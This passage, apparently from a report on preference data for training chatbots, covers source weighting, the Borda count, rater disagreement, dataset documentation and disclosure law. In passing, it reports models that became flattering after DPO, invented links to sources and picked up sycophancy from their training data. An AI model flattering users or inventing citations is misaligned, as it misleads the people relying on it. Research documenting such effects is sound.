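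The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). They explained 58% for changes limited to particular kinds of prompt, partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The method still predicted some odd, specific habits. After DPO, the model was more flattering about users' speculative physics theories and added more links to answers on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented.

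The 90% figure is limited evidence about values, because the researchers tested the predictions on prompts from the training dataset, and the features that stood out across the whole dataset mostly concerned formatting, tone and refusal. A developer can use this method to predict that a model will use more bold text or refuse less often, but would find it harder to predict a change in the model's stance on abortion.

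The team that ranked Olmo 3's values also tried to predict from the training data how the ranking would change. For each value, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated answers favouring the value from answers opposing it, and measured how far the training data pointed in that direction on average. The predictions were usually better than chance, and a random 1% of the data worked about as well as all of it. But much of this success may have come from predicting only whether the model would become more or less cautious overall, and the team described its results as somewhat inconclusive.

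Side effects are even harder to predict. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, measured how their behaviour changed on the others, and tried to predict these changes from how similar the values were. When they judged similarity by the values' written descriptions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.05. The best method, which used the model's internal activity while it processed answers that followed or violated each value, reached 0.45. The maximum possible for any measure of this kind was about 0.89. The names of the values a dataset rewards are therefore a poor guide to what else it will change. The paper cites earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

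## Combining sources: weights, conflicts and disagreement

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, although some reward opposite things. Movva and colleagues compared five datasets on twelve features general enough to occur in most of them. For 10,000 response pairs per dataset, a language model marked which response had more of each feature. The researchers then calculated how having more of a feature affected a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

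Raters in Reddit and Arena often had opposite preferences to those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM. Refusing an illegal or violent request helped in HH-RLHF, while refusing any request hurt badly on Arena. Across the datasets, raters generally liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, such as lists.

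These conflicts can arise even when the raters share the same values. A joke may suit a Reddit thread about cooking but annoy a crowdworker testing an assistant. A model trained on both sets of labels receives contradictory signals about jokes unless it can distinguish the two situations.

### How the weights settle a conflict

Suppose the raters in source A prefer a refusal to a compliant answer in 65% of comparisons, and those in source B do so in 25%. If A's share of the training weight is w, the pooled preference for refusing is

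0.65w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.4w

This exceeds 50% only if w is above 62.5%. A needs more than half the weight because its raters favour refusal less strongly than B's raters oppose it.

The exact solution from the first section shows how training on the pooled preference would change the model. The last column of the table is for a model assumed to refuse 20% of such requests before training.

| A's share of the weight | Pooled preference for refusing | Change in the odds of refusing at β = 0.1 | Refusal rate after training |
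|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | × 0.13 | 3% |
| 62.5% | 50% | × 1 | 20% |
| 75% | 55% | × 7.4 | 65% |

At β = 1, the refusal rates in the first and last rows would be 17% and 23%, so how much the weights matter depends on the KL penalty.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact solution, that nothing except refusal affects the score, and that both sources contain the same kinds of request. If the requests differ, a model can learn to refuse the kind in A and comply with the kind in B. The weight must also be A's share of the pairs in which exactly one response refuses, because other pairs contain no information about refusals.

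The effects that Movva and colleagues measured are smaller than those in the example. If their 14-point and 31-point effects mean that refusals won about 57% of the relevant comparisons in HH-RLHF and 34.5% on Arena, HH-RLHF would need 69% of the weight for the combined data to favor refusal.

Many developers join the files, which weights each source by its size. The versions that Ivison and colleagues used had 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF and 34,269 from Arena's 2024 data. If A and B had those sizes and the same proportion of relevant pairs, A would get 82% of the weight, and training would multiply the odds of refusing by about 24. If the developer cut A down to B's size, training would multiply the odds by 0.13, even though the raters' opinions were the same. A dataset's size depends on things like a company's budget or a website's popularity, so a developer who weights by size is still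 choosing whose values count for more.

### The Borda count

Pooled training favours the weighted-majority winner when there are two options, but with three or more it can favour an option that loses to another by majority vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled labels ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common. Roughly, the best-fitting scores have to reproduce how often each option wins overall, so an option with more wins gets a higher score.

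Suppose 60% of the students who ask a chatbot how to pay for college have low incomes and 40% have high incomes. The chatbot could tell them about Pell Grants (US government aid for low-income students), merit scholarships or private loans. The numbers in this invented example show how much each answer would benefit each group.

| Answer | Low-income students | High-income students | Average benefit | Borda count |
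|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Scholarships | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 70% |
| Private loans | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. The scholarship answer loses to it but beats the loan answer every time, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for Pell Grants, and the reward model scores it highest. Without the loan answer in the dataset, the reward model would score the Pell Grant answer highest. Whoever chooses the candidate responses can therefore change which of two answers a model prefers by adding a third that is nobody's favourite.

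Raters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. If the low-income students falsely claimed to prefer loans to scholarships, the Borda count would fall to 40% for scholarships and rise to 50% for loans, leaving Pell Grants in first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model may have a reason to do this.

In the researchers' example, most students have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants. A chatbot trained on the students' comparisons stops mentioning the grants, which slightly helps most users and greatly harms those who need the money. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

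### Scores that keep the disagreement visible

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some raters love and others hate should get a large s.

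Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmfulness, without giving the model the criterion used for each label. The responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in the model's scores when it was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the model could detect the effect of a factor missing from its input.

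They then gave reward models pairs of safe and harmful answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when judged by its average scores, but 13.4% of the time when the researchers scored each answer at the 1st percentile, near the bottom of its predicted range. With 1st-percentile scoring, the distributional model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

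The improvement therefore came from a decision to let serious objections outweigh approval. This rule makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, but on abortion it would penalise any answer that a minority of raters strongly disliked, even if most found it useful. The researchers also tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

### How often raters diverge

People usually take a majority vote because they assume disagreement is mostly error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this assumption on two datasets using individual annotators' labels. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners, unless all their preferences were slight or tied. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3.

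The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and often found more than one per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of each. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described the database software in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

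Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect these disagreements. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's average helpfulness scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to favour one side of a disputed question almost as firmly as it favours a response that everyone prefers.

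Comparisons also hide cases in which raters would have accepted both responses. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians rated responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged whether each response was acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses won majority approval. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

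Chua and colleagues argue that responses like these reflect different cultural or historical perspectives, but the 79% figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of responses, and if they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more winners. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable when the format lets them say so. A label that records only the winner loses this information.

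### Weights tuned on benchmarks

Developers of open models usually try several mixtures and keep one that scores well. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the developers of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model began with prompts from its SFT data, had GPT-4o rate responses to them, and then added groups of prompts to see how each affected the average score on their tests. The averages they list range from 60.54 to 62.27.

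The developers chose a mixture that scored below the highest average. They kept about 20,000 pairs on following precise instructions because these improved that skill, even though adding them lowered the average from 62.27 to 61.99. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they left these pairs out and added about 83,000 pairs based on real conversations with chatbots. The two models learned from different mixtures because of their test scores, and the developers stated no difference in the values they wanted.

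The choice of AI judge barely affected scores on the same tests. When the developers used five AI judges to label the same 10,000 prompts, the trained models' average scores all fell between 56.6 and 57.3. These scores give a developer little reason to prefer one judge to another, even if the judges would disagree on a moral question. Human-labelled datasets such as HelpSteer2 also gave better results after the developers regenerated both the responses and the labels with AI. Because both changed at once, this does not show that the AI judgements were better than the human ones.

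*Olmo 3* also chose mixtures by experiment and checked candidate models with informal "vibe-test" questions. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version, preference training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7 and lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a point on each test matters, and averaging the scores gives every test a fixed weight.

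When developers use benchmark scores to balance their data sources, they don't account for properties that the benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* linked the sycophancy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model mainly to the pairs contrasting a strong model with a weak one, which made up about half of its preference data. But Olmo 3's published results have no separate score for sycophancy, so the developers' benchmark table gave them no reason to change the balance.

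### Sending some pairs to people and the rest to AI

Developers can also combine sources pair by pair. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al.) proposes a routing system that predicts which pairs would benefit most from a human label, while an AI model labels the others. If the aim is to maximize the reward model's average performance, however, the human labels may mostly represent people whose preferences are already easy to learn.

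Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make the choice of people explicit. They start with AI predictions of what each person would prefer and estimate where those predictions are likely to be wrong. The value of asking person i about a pair is roughly

expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Uᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the current labels represent that person. The developer sets wᵢ, the person's importance to the application, and ρ, which controls how much extra priority goes to people the labels represent badly. The system picks the pair with the highest value, updates Uᵢ and repeats until the budget runs out.

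In the main experiments, the researchers doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the people and set ρ to −5. At that setting, the same reduction in error counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose Uᵢ is 0.7 as for someone at 0.9. A badly represented person outside the chosen group would therefore get priority over a well-represented person inside it, despite the doubled weight. At ρ = 1, only the chosen group would get priority.

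With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. These training runs used synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences, so the result does not show how well the method would work with real raters. The method also relies on three larger AI models to estimate where the first one is wrong. If all four confidently misjudge a group in the same way, the system will probably request few labels, if any, from that group. Ding and colleagues proved that maximising average accuracy can leave one group very badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's minimum needs.

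### Human-guided AI labelling

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a smaller set of human judgements to decide which to trust. People first checked some of the pairs carefully. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked examples in their prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the results. They then collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong and repeated the process eight times.

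This produced about a million pairs. To filter the rest automatically, the researchers trained a second reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it together with the first reward model and the language models. They kept 26 million pairs. Adding the discarded pairs with their chosen and rejected responses swapped raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

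In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone improved the average by 0.1 points, and filtering by people improved it by 2.3. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants added 3.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving people time, tools and instructions, which many crowdworkers lack.

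This method resolves conflicts between sources in favour of the people who checked the labels. If they value caution, the system may discard or reverse an Arena vote against a refusal as a mistake. That is appropriate when a rater preferred broken code to working code. On a matter of taste, it replaces one rater's preference with another's, and the higher benchmark score cannot show which rater was right.

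### Correcting a declared bias

Some preferences are common to nearly all raters, so changing the weights of the sources will not remove them. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let a developer name a feature that should not count, such as length, and add a term for it to the DPO loss:

−log σ(u + θ · (d⁺ − d⁻))

Here u is the usual DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses, d is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if not, and θ is how strongly a rater favours the feature. If the feature is length and θ is positive, the rater's taste for length already explains part of a long answer's win over a short one, so the model learns less from that pair and more from a pair where the short answer wins.

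The researchers first tested the correction on planted biases. They added signatures to UltraFeedback's responses and simulated raters who tended to favour names associated with women and with Black people. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a favoured name from about 50% to 96–99%, and the correction removed 81–95% of that shift. With MultiPref's real annotators, DPO lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens, and the correction removed about half of the increase.

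In MultiPref, annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown. From those preferences, the exact solution would have predicted a large increase in both Markdown and length, which is another reason to treat the refusal rates in the table above as an illustration.

Ferrara and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the labels alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If every rater favours longer answers, the data is equally consistent with longer answers being better and with all the raters being biased. The developer has to decide, and the researchers call this a normative choice that should involve the people it affects. By default, their method keeps features such as length at about their level before preference training, which preserves any bias the model already had.

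### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to keep a large group of raters from outweighing a small one. They start by guessing which raters belong together and training a reward model for each group. They then reassign each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrain the reward models, and repeat until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each step improves the chatbot for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. *MPO* (2025) contrasts this with the more familiar approach of adding up the rewards with fixed weights.

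In their tests, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Chatbots trained with that lopsided reward model beat the original model 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The max-min version won 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively. Small differences mean little here because the comparisons used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, but the smaller group did better with the max-min version in all three pairs of groups tested.

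Refusals are a harder case because one group's gain is the other's loss. Bradley–Terry labels determine the difference between two scores but not their overall level, so comparing how well off two groups are requires a common starting point. In the earlier example with sources A and B, if we ignore the KL penalty, the choice of starting point decides whether the chatbot complies or refuses, even though the labels are the same. If compliance counts as zero for both groups, refusals give B a negative score, so B is always worse off and the max-min rule makes the chatbot comply. If refusal counts as zero, compliance gives A a negative score and the same rule makes the chatbot refuse.

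The rule also protects a group of ten people as much as a group of ten thousand, whatever the group wants. This is attractive if the small group needs information about financial aid, but much less so if it consists of voters who want a chatbot to write abuse. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve protection before applying the rule.

### Different answers for different people

A developer can avoid some conflicts by training separate models or adjusting one model to each user. Movva and colleagues tried a limited form of this on Community Alignment. They first looked for the features on which annotators differed most, and the choice between paragraphs and bulleted lists stood out. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

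They then estimated this one preference separately for each annotator and left the rest of the prediction model unchanged. With 16 conversations per person, a standard measure of prediction accuracy on that person's other choices improved by about 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalise formatting without personalising politics. Adapting to everything a user rewards might improve predictions more, but it could create an echo chamber.

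Personalisation still requires a developer to decide which preferences may vary. Users can choose between lists and paragraphs without harming anyone else, but letting each user decide what a chatbot refuses could harm other people. Some outputs also have to be the same for everyone, such as a public notice that a city writes with a chatbot's help.

### Who should set the weights

Developers currently set the weights. They can test a mixture before releasing a model, and no outside group would want to vote on the hundreds of technical choices involved. The objection to this arrangement is that moral choices get lost among the technical ones. Tülu 3 reports its mixtures and the scores used to choose them, which is more than most companies disclose, but those scores don't show how the model's views would have changed under a different mixture.

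Arena's chief executive favours giving the decision to users. But some users vote far more often than others, and the Borda result implies that some can gain by voting dishonestly once they know that their votes determine a model's behaviour. Paid annotators have less reason to do this, but they may never use the model.

Experts have a strong claim to extra weight where a wrong answer can injure someone. But giving psychiatrists more weight than patients would not settle which psychiatrist to follow when they disagree about what a good answer should do, as the three psychiatrists did.

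Public consultations, such as those held by Anthropic and OpenAI, can be seen as more legitimate than a company's own judgement, but the public can be evenly divided too. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A national majority vote would decide the question by one percentage point, and regional votes could give different results.

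It is therefore more reasonable to divide the questions among groups than to give one group control of all the weights. Users could choose the format of their own answers, specialists could judge whether medical advice is dangerous, and a public process could consider refusals that affect other people. People would still disagree about who should decide some questions. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. A vet can say which methods cause injury, but whether it is acceptable to cause an animal pain is also a moral question, and a vet's opinion on that may deserve no extra weight.

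## What the makers of a preference dataset should record

A list of sources is a poor guide to how much each one influences a model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) combines eight preference datasets for training and gives the number of pairs from each. UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of the 796,391 pairs, or 43%. Ivison and colleagues used only 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback in their comparison of datasets. At that size, UltraFeedback would make up 12% of this mixture.

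The mixture also includes 93,301 pairs from SHP, about a quarter of that dataset, so readers would need to know the rule used to select them. It includes only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A reader who knew only that HH-RLHF was included might expect its harmlessness labels to make the model more cautious.

### Nine things to record

The table lists the information a reader needs to predict a dataset's effects. For each item, the second column gives a bias that is hard or impossible to detect without it.

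| What to record | Bias that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Where the prompts came from, and whether raters wrote them | People reward compliance with their own requests |
| Which models wrote the responses, and how the makers sampled them | The trained model picks up habits of the model that wrote the chosen responses |
| Who judged, or the exact version of the AI judge | A judge favours answers from related models |
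| The raters' instructions or the full judge prompt | Readers mistake the developer's priorities for the raters' tastes |
| Pay and time per judgement | Hurried raters reward confidence and polish |
| Each rater's labels, under a code instead of a name | A few busy raters dominate |
| How the makers settled disagreements | A narrow majority looks like a consensus |
| What the makers filtered out, and why | Contested pairs disappear |
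| Each source's weight in training | The largest source outvotes the others |

The makers of a preference dataset should record the instructions they gave annotators, because instructions change what a label means. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to follow their own opinions and gave them no external rubric, so each label records what someone liked. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first, so their labels record how they applied OpenAI's priorities.

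Even the output format can change an AI judge's verdicts. Jha had a model judge 500 pairs twice with the same prompt and settings, once writing its verdict in a structured format called JSON and once giving only the verdict. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of pairs. The model switched from response A to response B on 146 pairs and from B to A on three. A dataset card that named the judge but not the output format would omit the cause of a strong lean towards one position.

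The makers of a preference dataset should record how they filtered it. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that for HH-RLHF, Anthropic left out comparisons where the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, then gave all the others equal weight. A reader who didn't know this could conclude from the remaining pairs that workers nearly always had a clear favourite.

If a dataset records each annotator's labels, developers can run checks that majority labels alone don't allow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, so some labels record no preference. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers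 need to know that so many judgments depend on which annotators are included. These changes don't prove that the remaining annotators were right, since removing people also changes whose views count.

### What published datasets contain

The next table compares six datasets, with at least one from each kind of source.

| Dataset | Who judged | Can readers follow one rater across pairs? | Instructions or judge prompt | Who wrote each response |
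|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit voters | No, it has only total scores | Voters received none | Reddit users |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | Chatbot users | Yes, by anonymous code | A request to vote for the better answer | A named model |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | No | Excerpts and screenshots in the paper | Anthropic models, unnamed for each pair |
| Community Alignment | Paid workers | Yes, with a profile | Published in full | A Llama model |
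| HelpSteer3 | Specialists and other paid raters | No, but it has separate ratings for each pair | Published in the paper | Various models, unnamed for each pair |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | It has only one judge | Published in full | A named model |

The released HH-RLHF data does not show which pairs its few busiest workers judged, so nobody outside Anthropic can test whether those workers' preferences differed from the other workers'. HelpSteer3 includes several ratings per pair, but not the outlying ratings that NVIDIA removed.

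To compare two rater pools, a researcher needs to know who gave each label and needs members of both pools to judge the same responses. Jha tried to compare pools in four datasets and could do so in only two. HelpSteer2, as NVIDIA first released it, contained average scores with no rater identities. PRISM identifies its participants, but only one person rated each conversation. Jha blames discarded identities in both cases, but that explanation fits only HelpSteer2.

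*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several annotators' answers into a single label. It also reports that NVIDIA later released HelpSteer2's individual annotations. Without these, nobody outside NVIDIA could have measured how often the annotators disagreed.

### Datasheets, data statements and CrowdWorkSheets

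Dataset makers can use an existing format. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known one, a list of questions about why the makers created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who maintains it. It also covers who collected the data and what they earned. Its questions about labelling suit any dataset, so a maker can answer them without mentioning how often raters disagreed.

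*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a data statement that describes the variety of language in a dataset, the people who produced the text, and the annotators, including their age, gender, native language and training. These details would help a reader judge whether a preference for formal English came from a narrow group of annotators.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) fits human preference data best. It asks dataset makers which parts of the task are subjective, how they chose and paid annotators, and what exact instructions they gave. It also covers patterns of disagreement and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

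All three schemes appeared before AI labels became common in preference data, and they work poorly for an AI judge such as GPT-4, which has no age or native language. The closest equivalent to a rater's background is the judge's base model and its own preference training, which its developer may keep secret. A useful record for an AI judge would include the exact version, the whole prompt with its output format, the sampling settings and the order of the responses. It would also include how often the judge reversed its verdict when the order changed, and whether the judge shared a base model with the model in training or any model that wrote the responses. Developers could add these questions to CrowdWorkSheets, because its questions about disagreement apply just as well to a judge whose verdicts are inconsistent.

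### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 12 of which concern how the company acquired its data. The average score on those 12 was 31%. IBM met all 12, Anthropic three, OpenAI one and xAI none.

Many of the 12 concern web crawling and licensed text, so the more relevant results are in the reports on individual companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI said that the data for o3 included information from users, human trainers and researchers. The company did not disclose their instructions, pay or locations, or which models had generated synthetic data.

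According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic named labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in as sources of data for Claude 4, and said that workers on outside platforms select preferred answers. It published standards for those workers' wellbeing but not their pay. The index gave Anthropic no credit for the instructions in its 2022 paper, because it was unclear whether workers still followed them.

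A company could get a perfect score on the 12 indicators without reporting how it settled raters' disagreements or what prompt it gave an AI judge. It can also earn the point for labour practices by disclosing that it does not know what they are.

Companies used to publish more about how they chose values and collected preference data. Chalkidis graded documents on six model families with ten questions about these topics, and only the early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama contained detailed answers. Documents on later models had less detail or none, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). Chalkidis suggests that secrecy may be only part of the explanation, because companies now focus more on reasoning and rely more on AI feedback. If so, publishing judge prompts has become more important, since they now guide many of the judgments that instructions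 to raters used to guide.

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says that even among open models, very few come with human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Published information can also disappear. OpenAI released its full instructions for InstructGPT's contractors in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. He also says that outsiders can read OpenAI's Model Spec but cannot check whether the training data follows it.

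### What the law requires

The European and Californian rules on training data both cover preference labels, but neither set requires a company to tell the public what it asked its raters to prefer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues explain that this applies whether or not a company has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, so the summary must include preference data. The template sorts data by origin, such as public datasets, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, but has no field for raters' instructions or disagreements. A company could therefore describe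 a large purchase of human comparisons in a sentence or two.

The Code's Model Documentation Form goes further. It covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources it used for annotation and the models it used to generate synthetic data. Labelling responses is a form of annotation, so a complete answer should describe any human raters or AI judge, although the form does not specifically require the judge's prompt. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing this information, but they have to provide it only to regulators who request it, so the public may never see it. When Wan and colleagues completed their index, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole Code, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed any of it.

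California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI released to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. The full act, available in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, counts fine-tuning as training. It also requires developers to describe the types of data points in their datasets, which for a labelled dataset means the types of labels.

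The act therefore covers preference labels, but "pairwise comparisons by contractors" might be enough to describe them. It requires a high-level summary that includes the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and any cleaning. It does not require developers to disclose who the raters were or how often they agreed. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, which the act defines as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics. Responses written by a model could fit that definition, but it is less clear that a model's choice between two responses does.

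A short summary may satisfy a disclosure law without informing anyone. modelrepublic, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, criticises Anthropic's statement under AB 2013 on these grounds, arguing that the law was meant to give the public a deeper understanding of the data. For preference data, a developer could serve that purpose by publishing the labelling instructions and a breakdown of the labels by source.

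### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Publishing each rater's labels can compromise the rater's privacy, because even a code used in place of a name links everything that person wrote and chose. Community Alignment's median annotator completed 26 conversations, but one completed 249, which is often enough to reveal a good deal about someone's life and opinions. A profile with age, country and politics makes the person easier to recognise, especially in a small pool like HH-RLHF's 30 or so select workers.

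Dataset makers can reduce the risk to raters' privacy by obtaining consent, using broad age bands and giving detailed profiles only to researchers who accept conditions on their use. They could also do their own comparisons of rater groups and publish only the results. That protects raters better, but it stops outsiders from testing explanations that the makers did not consider. An AI judge has no privacy to protect, but its prompts may come from real users who do.

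Companies more often object that the information is valuable to competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding details of its human and synthetic data. The argument is strongest for the labels themselves, which a rival could train on without paying, and weaker for the countries where raters live or how often they disagree, which would help a rival little.

IBM's full score on data acquisition shows that a company can disclose more and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers have more reason than ordinary consumers to ask about training data. A company competing to build the most capable chatbot may lose more by disclosing and have fewer customers who ask. Independent auditors could check that company's claims by inspecting its instructions and labels in confidence, without giving the data to rivals.

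Xu and colleagues accept that preserving disagreement makes a dataset more expensive. How much more depends on which labels the makers have already paid for. A developer who pays three people to judge every pair and publishes only the majority's choice already has the individual labels, and can keep them by adding a few columns. Hiring several raters for every pair costs much more, but a sample of pairs is enough to measure disagreement. In Community Alignment, for example, collecting ten judgements for each shared prompt takes about 26,000 comparisons, or 11% of the dataset's total.

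Filtering rules, mixture weights and judge prompts take almost no effort to record while the work is under way, but they can be impossible to reconstruct later, particularly if the company that supplied the judge model has since withdrawn it.
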